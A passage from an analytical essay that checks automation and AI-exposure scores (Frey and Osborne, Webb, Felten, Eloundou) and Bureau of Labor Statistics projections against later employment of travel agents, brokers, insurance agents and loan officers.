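Six occupations are arguably an unfair test of these measures, because economists designed the measures to explain changes across the whole workforce. For routine work, this is a good objection. By Autor's count, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from about 60 per cent of US employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. These were mostly middle-wage jobs, and the task approach explains why their share fell while the shares of better-paid professional work and worse-paid service work rose. Professionals' tasks need judgement, and cleaners and carers have to adapt to physical surroundings that no programmer can fully describe.

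*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* also reports that changes in tasks could account for 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

A measure can work well for large groups of occupations and still be not much better than a coin toss at predicting which of two will do worse. Suppose that differences in routine work explain 9 per cent of the variation in job growth between occupations (a correlation of −0.3), and that the rest is random and normally distributed. If two occupations' scores are a full two standard deviations apart, the more routine one will do worse about 67 per cent of the time. But if we compare 30 occupations at each score, the noise largely cancels out, and the more routine group will do worse on average more than 99 per cent of the time.

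The noise cancels only if the shocks to each occupation are independent. The intermediaries shared a shock, because the web gave customers a new way to buy in all six markets at once. An index that ignores self-service can therefore be wrong in the same direction about a whole group of sales jobs. The 46 per cent figure also combines sales jobs with clerical ones, which hides the difference between brokers and their clerks.

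Occupations can also lose routine tasks without losing workers. Almost half of the effect that Autor and colleagues measured came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 to track the tasks employers wanted done, and found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as the movement of workers between occupations. Many stockbrokers, for example, later gave up taking orders and charged for advice instead. Their 1977 score would have measured how much of their work was routine, but not whether they would find another service to sell.

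The reply does not help the offshorability index. Ozimek compared 414 occupations, which should have been enough to detect a moderately strong relationship despite the noise, and he found none.

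## Automation and AI exposure scores, checked against the web era

The best-known automation score put travel agents in the safest quarter of US occupations and rated estate agents, insurance agents and loan officers as very likely to be automated. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the web era. The score dates from 2013, so it doesn't count as a forecast of the web's earlier effects, but it can be compared with what has happened since. Newer scores rate exposure to AI in particular. Researchers have tested about a dozen old and new scores against unemployment records and found that the scores predicted very little on their own.

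### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which jobs computers could take over by learning from large amounts of data instead of following a programmer's rules. They could not use routine task intensity to answer this, because that measure is based on the assumption that computers do only routine work. They expected machines to drive trucks and do legal writing before long, but not to persuade people.

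They started with a workshop at Oxford University, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and gave each a label of 1 or 0. A 1 meant that existing equipment, given enough data, could do every task in the job. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Loan officers, cashiers and insurance underwriters got a 1, while event planners and hotel concierges got a 0. The experts labelled only these 70 of the study's 702 occupations, although Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, describe the study as asking experts to score all 702.

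Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to represent what computers still found difficult.

| Difficulty for computers | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perceiving and handling objects | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces |
| Creativity | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

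A statistical model then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which gives occupations with similar ratings similar scores but doesn't force the relationship to follow a straight line. For each occupation it estimates a hidden number *f*, which is high when the ratings resemble those of jobs labelled 1. It turns *f* into a probability with the formula

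P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

so an *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an *f* of 2 gives 0.88, and an *f* of −2 gives 0.12.

The model scored all 702 occupations, including the 70 that experts had labelled, and its scores sometimes differed sharply from their labels. Waiters had a label of 0 but a score of 0.94, and surveyors had a label of 1 but a score of 0.38.

To check the model, the researchers trained it on half the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one job labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model scored the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the experts' opinions, so the model could do well on this test even if it repeated any mistakes they made about jobs such as loan officer.

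The study became famous for classing 47 per cent of US jobs as high risk, meaning that they were in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

### The scores and later employment

The probabilities in the table come from the study's appendix, the household counts from Data USA, and the payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey.

| Test occupation | Computerisation probability | Rank out of 702 (1 is safest) | Household count, 2014–2024 | Payroll count, 2019–2025 |
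|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities sales agents | 0.016 | 74 | −17% | +12% |
| Travel agents | 0.099 | 168 | −7% | −17% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | 338 | about 0 | −4% |
| Real estate sales agents | 0.86 | 497 | +31% (with brokers) | +17% (with brokers) |
| Insurance sales agents | 0.92 | 565 | +19% | +17% |
| Real estate brokers | 0.97 | 663 | +31% (with sales agents) | +17% (with sales agents) |
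| Loan officers | 0.98 | 686 | not available | −11% (from 2020) |

The computerisation probability describes the web era as a whole badly. It ranks the loser above the survivor in only two of eight pairs, both involving securities sales agents, while Blinder's offshorability index did so in seven. But a random ordering would get two or fewer pairs right about four times in fifteen, so six occupations are too few to show that the score is worse than guessing.

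The years after 2013 are a fairer test. In the household data, the occupations with the highest scores grew most, so the ranking is almost exactly backwards. Those data also show securities sales agents declining, but that is doubtful because the employer survey shows them growing. In the payroll data, three of the six occupations shrank and three grew. Pairing each shrinking occupation with each growing one gives nine pairs, and the shrinking one had the higher score in five of them, about what chance would give.

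Higher mortgage rates could account for the 11 per cent fall in payroll jobs among loan officers, who had the highest probability and look like the score's best result. Compared with May 2011, the number of loan officers was down by only 4 per cent.

Some of the differences between similar jobs are hard to explain. Securities and insurance agents both sell financial products under licence, but the probability of automation is 0.016 for securities agents and 0.92 for insurance agents. For personal financial advisers it is 0.58. By these scores, a stockbroker who stopped taking orders and became an adviser would have moved from one of the safest jobs on the list to a fairly risky one, but stockbrokers who made that move did well.

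The scores fit the clerks better. Brokerage clerks and insurance claims clerks both scored 0.98, and both have lost jobs while brokers and insurance agents gained them. But loan clerks lost jobs faster than loan officers despite scoring slightly lower, at 0.92.

### Was the low score for travel agents a mistake?

By the time Frey and Osborne published, the number of travel agents on payrolls had fallen by nearly half. Their study rated jobs as they existed in 2010, so a low score could have been right for the agents who were left. O*NET bases many of its ratings on surveys of people in the occupation. Agents in 2010 probably spent less of their time issuing simple air tickets than agents in 1995 had, and more of it planning complicated trips that took some persuasion to sell.

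Employment figures partly support this defence. The number of travel agents on payrolls fell by only about 1 per cent between May 2011 and May 2019, so reading the 2013 score as a sign that the worst was over would have been correct until the pandemic. The number has dropped since then, but because the pandemic stopped people travelling, the drop is poor evidence of what computers can do.

The defence doesn't explain the other occupations' scores. Estate agents scored 0.86 and insurance agents 0.92, even though those who remained in 2010 had also survived a technology that took over part of their work.

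A second defence is that the score was never meant to forecast employment. Frey and Osborne write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, as well as cases where software takes over some tasks and frees workers to do others. It is therefore unfair to say they predicted that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear.

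But the disclaimer applies more convincingly to the number of jobs lost than to the order in which they would go. The same study suggests reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers replacing workers in high-scoring occupations "relatively soon", perhaps within a decade or two. There were more estate agents and insurance agents in 2023 than in 2013, so the ranking was a poor guide at the time to which of these jobs to avoid. The second decade doesn't end until 2033, so the claim about what is technically possible could still prove right, particularly now that language models can hold a conversation with a client.

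### Occupations that writers said were at risk

In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel looked up what had happened to 27 occupations that prominent works on automation had used as examples of jobs in danger. Together they grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs.

Only robots and recent AI seemed to threaten ten of the occupations, such as truck drivers and translators. Older kinds of software had already affected the other 17. The first group grew by 13.9 per cent and the second by 2.7 per cent. Handel concluded that the largest declines mostly came from established technologies, which take decades to have their full effect.

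Employment of reservation and ticket agents, who belong to the second group, fell by 36 per cent between 1999 and 2009 and by about 20 per cent between 2008 and 2018, so the decline slowed even as AI improved. Employment of loan officers, who are in the same group, rose by 49 per cent in the first period and fell by 3.5 per cent in the second.

Handel also calculated how unusual a 47 per cent loss of jobs over twenty years would be. An occupation would need to shrink by roughly a quarter each decade. Of the 669 occupations he could follow from 1999 to 2018, 15 per cent shrank that fast, and they had held only 9 per cent of jobs at the start. This comparison is useful for judging predictions of mass unemployment, but it treats the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses, which its authors had said it was not. The data also end before language models were in wide use.

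The same study allows an easier test of the computerisation probabilities. It lists 30 occupations that lost large numbers of jobs between 1999 and 2018, each shrinking by at least 43 per cent. In Frey and Osborne's appendix, 29 of the 30 have a probability above 0.7, compared with only 45 per cent of all the scored occupations. Data entry keyers have 0.99, telephone operators 0.97 and word processors 0.81. The exception is computer programmers, at 0.48, and the bureau's own research attributes their decline mostly to offshoring.

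Hindsight accounts for some of this. Many of the losses came before 2013. The experts had also labelled eight of the 30 occupations by hand, including file clerks and switchboard operators, and giving switchboard operators a 1 would have taken little foresight.

Many jobs with high scores grew. Cashiers scored 0.97, and their number rose by 2.8 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Labourers who move freight and stock by hand scored 0.85, and their number rose by 27.5 per cent, probably because online shopping filled more warehouses. Most of the clerical and factory jobs that collapsed also had high scores, so the scores would have been little help to someone choosing between two high-scoring occupations.

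### Scores based on patents, abilities and language models

Later researchers tried to replace a general judgement about computers with evidence about particular technologies. The economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of job tasks. An occupation gets a high score if many patents describe machines that do tasks listed for it. Webb produced separate scores for software, robots and AI.

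The software score comes closest to a test of the web era, because software patents include systems for booking, trading and comparing prices. A patent for reserving airline seats would match a ticket agent's task of making reservations, whether an agent or a passenger used the system. The method could therefore pick up self-service even if nobody had predicted it. But software that recommends shares would match a stockbroker's tasks in the same way, and a forecaster could not tell from the match that customers would keep paying brokers for advice. Nor could a forecaster have learned from patents that airlines would stop paying travel agents commission.

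Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. They asked online gig workers how closely applications of AI, such as image recognition, related to the abilities that O*NET lists for each job, such as understanding speech. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities closely related to those applications. All six test occupations depend heavily on speaking, listening and reading, so this method should rate them fairly close together. It is therefore more useful for comparing them with manual jobs, such as bricklaying, than with one another.

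The most influential score for language models comes from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. People and a language model both rated each O*NET task by asking whether access to such a model could cut the time it takes by at least half. A task counts as E1 if the language model alone could do this, and as E2 if it would also take additional software built around the model. An occupation's score is

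exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in each category. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list the resulting scores for 923 occupations.

| Test occupation | Exposure to language models | Tasks rated |
|---|---|---|
| Securities sales agents | 0.600 | 30 |
| Loan officers | 0.583 | 30 |
| Insurance sales agents | 0.579 | 19 |
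| Travel agents | 0.562 | 8 |
| Real estate brokers | 0.500 | 19 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.452 | 21 |
| Real estate sales agents | 0.439 | 33 |

All of these scores lie between 0.44 and 0.60, on a scale where dishwashers score 0 and mathematicians score 1. Rating one task differently could also change the order. O*NET lists only eight tasks for travel agents, and one E1 task and seven E2 tasks, for instance, would produce their score. Moving one task from E2 to E1 would have raised it to 0.625, above securities sales agents, and moving one from E2 to no exposure would have tied travel agents with real estate brokers.

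This score rates a different technology, so it shouldn't be faulted for missing what the web did. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that the jobs the web hurt are the ones AI is likely to hurt. Reservation agents lost work to websites at least as fast as anyone, yet they score well below stockbrokers.

Clerks are again somewhat easier to separate from sellers. Brokerage clerks score 0.700 and brokers 0.600, but loan clerks and loan officers both score 0.583.

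### Why the scores go out of date

In 2013, Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs still failed to convince judges they were human, even in text-only conversations. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in highly creative work over the next few decades, and gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation. A decade later, Eloundou and colleagues gave mathematicians the highest possible exposure score. That score measures whether a tool could halve the time tasks take, which can happen without replacing the person. But much of the gap between the two scores reflects improvements in what computers could do.

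The language-model scores are becoming outdated too. The formula gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build the extra software they need. Companies have since built a lot of it, and AI agents now search databases, fill in forms and use other programs. If every E2 task counted in full, the travel agents' score would rise from 0.56 to between 0.63 and 1, depending on how many of their tasks are E2, without any change in the work they do.

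Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, it would grow 256-fold in two years. An exposure rating from 2023 is therefore best read as a record of what people thought AI could do then, and a low rating gives little reassurance that a job is safe from AI now.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes updating exposure scores regularly. Its method gives a language model recent news articles and research abstracts before it rates each of O*NET's 18,796 job-task combinations. Where these ratings differed from ones the model gave without any evidence, human and automated judges preferred the evidence-based ratings more than 72 per cent of the time. The evidence-based ratings also matched actual use of AI more closely. They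 therefore describe current AI better, but these comparisons don't test whether they predict job losses.

Gupta and Kumar have a different objection to the older scores, which assume AI takes over tasks one at a time and leaves the rest of the job to a person. An AI agent can start from a goal, choose its own tools and deliver finished work. Online booking similarly took the whole sale away from travel agents.

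Their alternative multiplies four things for each task and adds up the results: how important the task is, how well AI performs it, how far AI can complete it without handing it to a person, and how widely employers in the region have adopted AI. They project that 93 per cent of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will reach at least "moderate risk" by 2030. But they assume the adoption figures, using a formula that gives 0.60 for the area in 2025 and 0.91 in 2030. This raises every occupation's score by about half over those five years, whatever its work involves.

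The method also undercounts the sales tasks that need a person, because it identifies them by keywords such as "negotiate." It found only one such task among the 15 for sales representatives of services. It missed consulting clients after a sale to resolve their problems, because the description of that task contained none of the keywords. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge this flaw, which resembles the one in the routine-task measures.

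### Testing the scores against unemployment records

Researchers usually defend an exposure score by showing that employment or wages fell in high-scoring occupations. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, argue that this misses people who lose their jobs while the occupation grows, because new hires can outnumber them. They collected monthly unemployment insurance records from every US state for 2010 to 2020. These record each claimant's most recent occupation, from which the researchers calculated

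unemployment risk = claimants ÷ (claimants + people employed)

for each broad occupation group, state and month. If a state has 2,000 claimants from sales jobs and 98,000 people working in sales, the risk is 2 per cent.

They then measured how much of the variation in this risk each score explained. The computerisation probability explained 0.1 per cent. The best single score, which Melanie Arntz and colleagues produced in response to Frey and Osborne using a fuller set of job characteristics, explained 10.7 per cent. The typical score from the newest group, which includes those by Webb, Felten and Eloundou, explained 2.7 per cent.

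The scores were also only weakly related to one another. On average, an occupation's position on one score explained only 11 per cent of the variation in another. Webb's software score even tended to be lower for occupations that scored higher on an older measure of computer use.

Frank, Ahn and Moro also combined all the scores in one model using LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that add little. Together the scores explained 29.8 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk. A model using only education, skills, state, year and month explained 57.4 per cent, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment and that no single score is enough.

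The improvement is large, but it may not help forecast what will happen to a particular job, partly because the records divide the workforce into only about 22 broad groups. Travel agents, securities agents, insurance agents and estate agents all belong to "sales", along with cashiers and shop assistants. The study therefore assigns four of the six test occupations the same unemployment risk and can't show whether any score distinguishes them.

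The small number of groups may also make the combined model look more powerful than it is. The data contain 140,274 observations, but each score takes only about 22 different values, one per group. With a dozen scores, a model can come close to giving each group its own average risk. It might then capture the fact that construction workers, whose work slows in winter, often claim unemployment benefit and lawyers rarely do, without capturing any effect of technology. The researchers tested the model on observations left out of its training data, and it still did well. But predicting the risk for construction workers in Ohio in April is not very hard if the training data include construction workers in Ohio in March. A stricter test would train the model without any construction workers, then use it to predict their risk from the scores alone.

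Another problem is that the model includes Eloundou's score for exposure to language models, but its unemployment data end in 2020, before employers were using language models on any scale. Language models therefore cannot have caused that unemployment. If the score helps to predict it, the score must reflect some other feature of the jobs, such as how much of the work is done at a desk.

In the full model, a higher computerisation probability was associated with lower unemployment risk after accounting for the other scores and controls. So was greater exposure to language models, though the effect was small. This does not prove that a high score protects workers, because individual weights are hard to interpret in a model with many overlapping variables. But some scores improved the predictions by counting in the opposite direction from what their names suggest. Webb's software score, the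 most relevant to the web, received a weight of zero.

The scores did somewhat better at predicting changes in the skills that occupations require. Adding all of them to a model that used only the occupation and the year improved its predictions of skill change by 61 per cent. But two scores built from similar surveys gave opposite predictions, with one predicting more change and Felten's predicting less.

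### Whether combining the scores helps

Across broad groups of workers, the combined model clearly beat each individual score. But a forecaster would have had trouble using it in advance, because its weights came from the same decade of unemployment data it was used to explain. The relationships between the scores and unemployment also changed over time. The older measure of computer use predicted high unemployment risk increasingly well until 2016, then less well, and by 2020 it was associated with low risk, perhaps because people who worked on computers could work from home during the pandemic.

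A simple average of exposure scores requires no choice of weights. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares its own exposure model with six others, finds considerable disagreement, and offers career seekers an average of five models. This makes the advice less dependent on one research team's assumptions. But averaging helps only if the errors in different scores tend to cancel out, and the study does not compare its average with later job losses. An average also treats every high score as a warning, whereas the combined unemployment model worked partly by counting some high scores as signs of lower risk.

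When the computerisation probability and the language-model score are averaged, the two occupations that shrank in the web era still rank above only one of the four that grew. The mean is 0.33 for travel agents and 0.53 for reservation agents, the two that shrank. Among those that grew, it is 0.31 for securities sales agents, 0.65 for real estate sales agents, 0.75 for insurance agents and 0.78 for loan officers.

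Some newer measures avoid expert ratings by recording what people actually use AI for, but they also give conflicting results. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared several of them with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth for 2024 to 2034. More exposed occupations had lower projected growth when the paper measured exposure from consumers' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but higher projected growth when it used a survey of workers. Because these are projections rather than outcomes, the comparison can't show which measure is right, but it does show that the choice of data can determine whether exposed jobs appear to have a good or a bad future.

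*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) argues that researchers should have to show that an exposure score is valid before others rely on it, and cites a systematic review that found different methods often reach contradictory conclusions. Even a score that ranked occupations correctly could appear to predict the effects of AI when something else was causing the losses. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

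## Official employment projections for travel agents since the 1980s

Unlike exposure scores, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections give a number of jobs and a date. The bureau projected that the number of US travel agents would grow by 54 per cent between 1988 and 2000. It was still projecting growth in 1997. By early 2004 it was projecting a decline, but about a quarter of agents' payroll jobs had already gone.

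### How the bureau projects an occupation

The bureau starts with the labour force. It multiplies the projected population of each age, sex and ethnic group by the share likely to be working or looking for work. It then projects the output of the whole economy, and from that the number of jobs in each of about 300 industries. Finally it divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using a staffing pattern that gives each occupation's share of the industry's staff:

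jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry's jobs × occupation's share) + self-employed

Analysts raise or lower the share when they expect technology or business practice to change it. In its notes on the 2002–12 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics told analysts to treat 10 per cent as a small change in a share, 20 per cent as moderate and 35 per cent as large.

Suppose travel agencies employ 100,000 people, 60 per cent of them agents, and the industry is projected to grow by 10 per cent. If an analyst makes a small cut to the agents' share, to 54 per cent, the projection is 59,400 agents, almost no change. If the analyst makes a large cut, to 39 per cent, the projection is 42,900, a fall of 29 per cent. The analyst's judgement can therefore affect the projection more than all the economic modelling that comes before it.

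### Ten projections and what followed

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have checked two of its early projections, in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) and *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt, 2010). The 2002–12 figure comes from the bureau's careers magazine, the Occupational Outlook Quarterly (2004), and the 2014–24 figure from Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. Careers and education sites repeat some of the others: EdInformatics' *travel agent* for 2004–14, CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for: Travel Agents* for 2016–26, and Vault for the projection to 2029.

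| Period | Projected change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | +54% | −6% |
| 1996–2006 | +24% | −29% |
| 2002–2012 | −14% | −35% by May 2011 (payroll jobs) |
| 2004–2014 | Decline | −28% |
| 2006–2016 | About +1% | −19% |
| 2014–2024 | −12% | −17% by 2025 |
| 2016–2026 | −9% | −25% by 2025 |
| 2019–2029 | −26% | −17% by 2025 (payroll jobs) |
| 2024–2034 | About +2% | Too early to judge |
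| 2025–2035 | Little or no change | Too early to judge |

Except where marked, the outcomes come from the bureau's National Employment Matrix, which includes the self-employed. The bureau stopped counting second jobs in the matrix in 2008 and unpaid family workers in 2014, so some of the later falls are slightly exaggerated. Wyatt labels his figures as wage and salary jobs, but they probably include the self-employed too, because his 2006 figure of 101,167 agents is about 14,000 higher than the employer survey's figures from shortly before and after. The +1 per cent projection for 2006–16 is less certain than the others, because the bureau's published summary of that round has no figure for travel agents.

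Six of these periods have ended. The bureau got the direction right in three, starting in 2002, 2004 and 2014, and each time it projected that an existing decline would continue. In all six it expected more agents than there were, though the 2014–24 projection was only about five percentage points too high, despite the pandemic. Only the projection to 2029 now looks as if it could be too low.

The missed projection for 2006–16 is relevant to how much to trust the latest one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the 2006–16 projection when the payroll count was flat and expected it to stay flat, but the recession ended that stretch. The count is flat again, and the bureau again projects little or no change.

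### Why the first two projections failed

For 1988–2000, the bureau correctly expected business travel and disposable income to rise. Alpert and Auyer say its projection for travel agent employment was wrong because nobody in 1988 anticipated the internet or the online services that let people book their own travel.

Their own figures suggest that this is incomplete. When they reran the projection with the true size of each industry, it was still 67 per cent too high for travel agents. When they used the true staffing patterns instead, it was out by only 0.4 per cent. So the bureau had been almost exactly right about the size of the industries that employed agents, but wrong about the share of their staff who would be agents.

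Agencies getting by with fewer agents fits the figures better than customers simply leaving for airline websites, which should have made the industry smaller than projected. Online sales were also still small in 2000. The 1999 change in occupation codes, which may have moved some agents into other categories, fits the figures better too.

The second projection failed for the opposite reason. Wyatt's industry figures show that the bureau expected jobs in passenger transportation arrangement, the industry that includes travel agencies, to grow by 30 per cent between 1996 and 2006. They fell by 21 per cent. If the bureau had known how many jobs the industry would have in 2006 and changed nothing else, it would have projected about 106,000 agents, close to the actual 101,000. This assumes that all agents worked in that industry, which is only roughly true. The bureau had allowed for a fall of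 about 5 per cent in agents' share of the industry's staff, but not for the industry shrinking as airlines cut commissions and customers booked elsewhere.

Both projections would have been more accurate if the bureau had used a much cruder method and assumed that travel agents would keep the same share of all US jobs. For 2000, this method would have projected about 164,000 agents instead of 219,000; the actual number was 133,000. For 2006, it would have projected about 162,000 instead of 176,000.

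### When the bureau first expected the web to cut jobs

In November 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a projection of 24 per cent growth. By February 2004, the publication date given in its *Employment by major occupational group* (2004) for the 2002–12 projections, it was projecting a fall of 14 per cent. The Occupational Outlook Quarterly attributed the projected fall to people's growing use of websites to make their own travel arrangements. The bureau published new projections every two years, so there were two rounds in between, and one of those may already have shown a decline.

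The bureau was therefore predicting by about 2004, four years after the payroll peak, that the web would cut travel agents' jobs. The delay may have been longer, because the matrix shows 142,000 agents in 1996 and only 133,000 in 2000, which would put the peak before 2000. But the change of codes makes the two figures hard to compare.

Even then the bureau expected a slow decline, from 118,500 agents in 2002 to about 102,000 in 2012. The matrix count for 2004 was already 103,000. Almost all of the projected ten-year loss had therefore happened within two years, and most of it before many readers could have seen the projection. Payroll jobs in the employer survey fell by a similar 13 per cent between 2002 and May 2004.

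In its 1988 projection, the bureau included travel agents among the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest. A student who read the 2004 projection and decided against becoming a travel agent would have made a good decision.

### The same projections for brokers

In 1988 the bureau expected almost identical growth for travel agents and securities sales agents. Securities sales agents ranked 11th on its list of the fastest-growing occupations, and travel agents ranked 12th.

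| Occupation | 1988–2000: projected | Actual | 1996–2006: projected | Actual | 2002–12: projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | +54% | −6% | +24% | −29% | −14% |
| Securities sales agents | +55% | +58% | +38% | +22% | +13% |
| Real estate brokers | +20% | −17% | +14% | +69% | +5% (with sales agents) |
| Insurance sales agents | +14% | −11% | not evaluated | not evaluated | +8% |
| Loan officers | +22% | +31% | +28% | +94% | |

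The projected number of securities sales agents in 2000 was within 2 per cent of the actual number. The forecasters expected rising incomes to increase demand for both travel agents and securities sales agents, so their method did not show that one job was in more danger than the other.

The bureau's projections for real estate and lending were also inaccurate. Wyatt blames the housing bubble for many of the 1996–2006 projections that were too low, and changes in how the survey classified jobs probably account for some of the swing in the figures for real estate brokers.

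The 2002–12 projections deserve more credit. The bureau expected the internet to hold back jobs for travel agents, insurance agents and estate agents, but it projected a decline only for travel agents. It thought richer investors would want more advice from securities sales agents. This ordering was right, and better than the one given by the computerisation probability nine years later. But the analysts had a big advantage because they could already see travel agents' numbers falling.

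### The record for all occupations

The bureau's projection for travel agents was unusually inaccurate. Alpert and Auyer compared projected and actual employment in 338 occupations and found an average error of 23 per cent. The error for travel agents was 64 per cent, and only 22 occupations had errors of 60 per cent or more. Of the 20 occupations that the bureau expected to grow fastest, all grew except travel agents and electrical engineers. The number of electrical engineers fell partly because the bureau began counting computer engineers separately.

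The bureau correctly projected whether employment would grow or decline in about 70 per cent of the 338 occupations. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every occupation, which would have been right 69 per cent of the time because 232 of them grew. The bureau foresaw only 32 of the 106 declines.

Wyatt made a similar comparison for 1996–2006, using simple rules as well as the bureau's projections.

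| Method | Direction correct | Average error | Average error, weighted by size of occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bureau's projections | 66.2% | 26.9% | 15.3% |
| Every occupation keeps its share of all jobs | 67.7% | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| Regression line through 1986–96 | 64.7% | 28.9% | 16.1% |
| Straight line from 1986 and 1996 | 66.9% | 32.3% | 21.2% |

The bureau predicted the size of employment changes more accurately than all the simple rules did, but usually by a small margin. Two of the rules were more accurate on direction. One of these assumed that every occupation keeps its share of total employment, which means predicting growth for every occupation when total employment is rising.

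The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the bureau's 2006–16 projections got the direction of employment change right 78 per cent of the time. They were more accurate than the constant-share rule for 461 occupations and less accurate for 298, though the rule was slightly more accurate across sales occupations as a group. The projections were right only 57 per cent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, which isn't much better than chance. That figure is probably the most relevant for somebody choosing between two careers.

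The projections are more reliable for large occupations than for small ones. In Alpert and Auyer's evaluation, the average error was 15 per cent for occupations with more than 600,000 workers and 24 per cent for those with 50,000 to 100,000, which now include travel agents. With an error of that size, a projection of about 61,500 agents in 2035 could mean an actual number anywhere from roughly 50,000 to 80,000.

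### How the bureau now allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses AI exposure scores, first Felten's and later Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to research, according to its slides. Analysts then decide whether AI will change an occupation's share of the staff in each industry. The bureau does not convert the scores into job losses. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains this approach through case studies from the 2023–33 projections.

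In legal services, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI to save both lawyers and paralegals time on reviewing documents. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* projects that employment will grow by 5.2 per cent for lawyers by 2033, but by only 1.2 per cent for paralegals.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also explains each change it makes to an occupation's share of employment. For 2024–34 it cut the share for claims adjusters because software and AI would automate much of their work, and the share for loan officers because automated systems reduce the need for contact with customers. It raised the share for personal financial advisers because an ageing population wants advice, though it allowed for some customers using automated advisers instead. The Bureau therefore considers what customers want, which most exposure scores leave out.

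The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its latest projections, *Employment Projections* (2026), on 27 August 2026. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent from 2025 to 2035. Office and administrative support is expected to have the largest fall, at 4.0 per cent or 752,100 jobs, partly because of automation, including AI. The bureau expects sales jobs to fall by 1.4 per cent because of online shopping and AI, and thinks generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts and media. But it expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent, because companies will need people to build and run AI systems.

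These changes are small for a decade, partly because of the bureau's assumptions. It assumes full employment in 2035, so the total number of jobs follows from the size of the labour force. The projections therefore can't show AI causing mass unemployment, however capable it becomes. The bureau also assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change. Unequal effects would change it, but the bureau says it has no data for estimating them.

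The bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

Alongside the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, using three theoretical scores and two measures of how people use AI. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the highest category. The bureau does not present the categories as forecasts, and the theoretical scores are based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

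### Is gradual change a safe assumption?

The bureau expects AI to change employment slowly, partly because past technologies mostly did. It cites Handel's study of occupations that writers had thought were at risk. It also reasons that jobs combine many tasks, that employers need time to work out how to use a new tool, and that the tool may change what workers do without reducing how many are needed. *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, from a state that uses the bureau's assumptions, says more bluntly that displacement takes longer than technologists expect.

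The average rate of job loss for travel agents over the whole period fits this description, but the steep losses just after 2000 do not. People who trained as agents in 1999 faced those losses soon afterward, even though the average rate was slow.

The losses also came mostly in downturns, which the bureau leaves out of its projections because it is interested in long-term trends. That makes sense if employers rehire once the economy recovers, but travel agencies didn't. If companies use the next recession to replace staff with AI, the bureau's projections will again miss the timing of the job losses, and perhaps some of the permanent loss.

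The argument that employers need time applies less well to travel, because customers could start booking on Expedia, and airlines could stop paying commission, without agencies redesigning anyone's job. It applies better to AI that companies install in their own offices than to AI that customers use instead of calling a company.

The bureau still has good reason to be cautious about projecting job losses from new technology. Between 1988 and 2000 it expected automation to cut the number of hand packers by 12 per cent, but the number rose by 61 per cent. It also expected bar-code readers to limit the hiring of cashiers, whose numbers grew by 42 per cent. It underestimated the decline in typists, projecting a fall of 6 per cent when the actual fall was 51 per cent. If the bureau had reacted more strongly to every new technology, it would have caught more of the 74 declines it missed, but it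 would also have added to the 30 occupations it wrongly expected to shrink.

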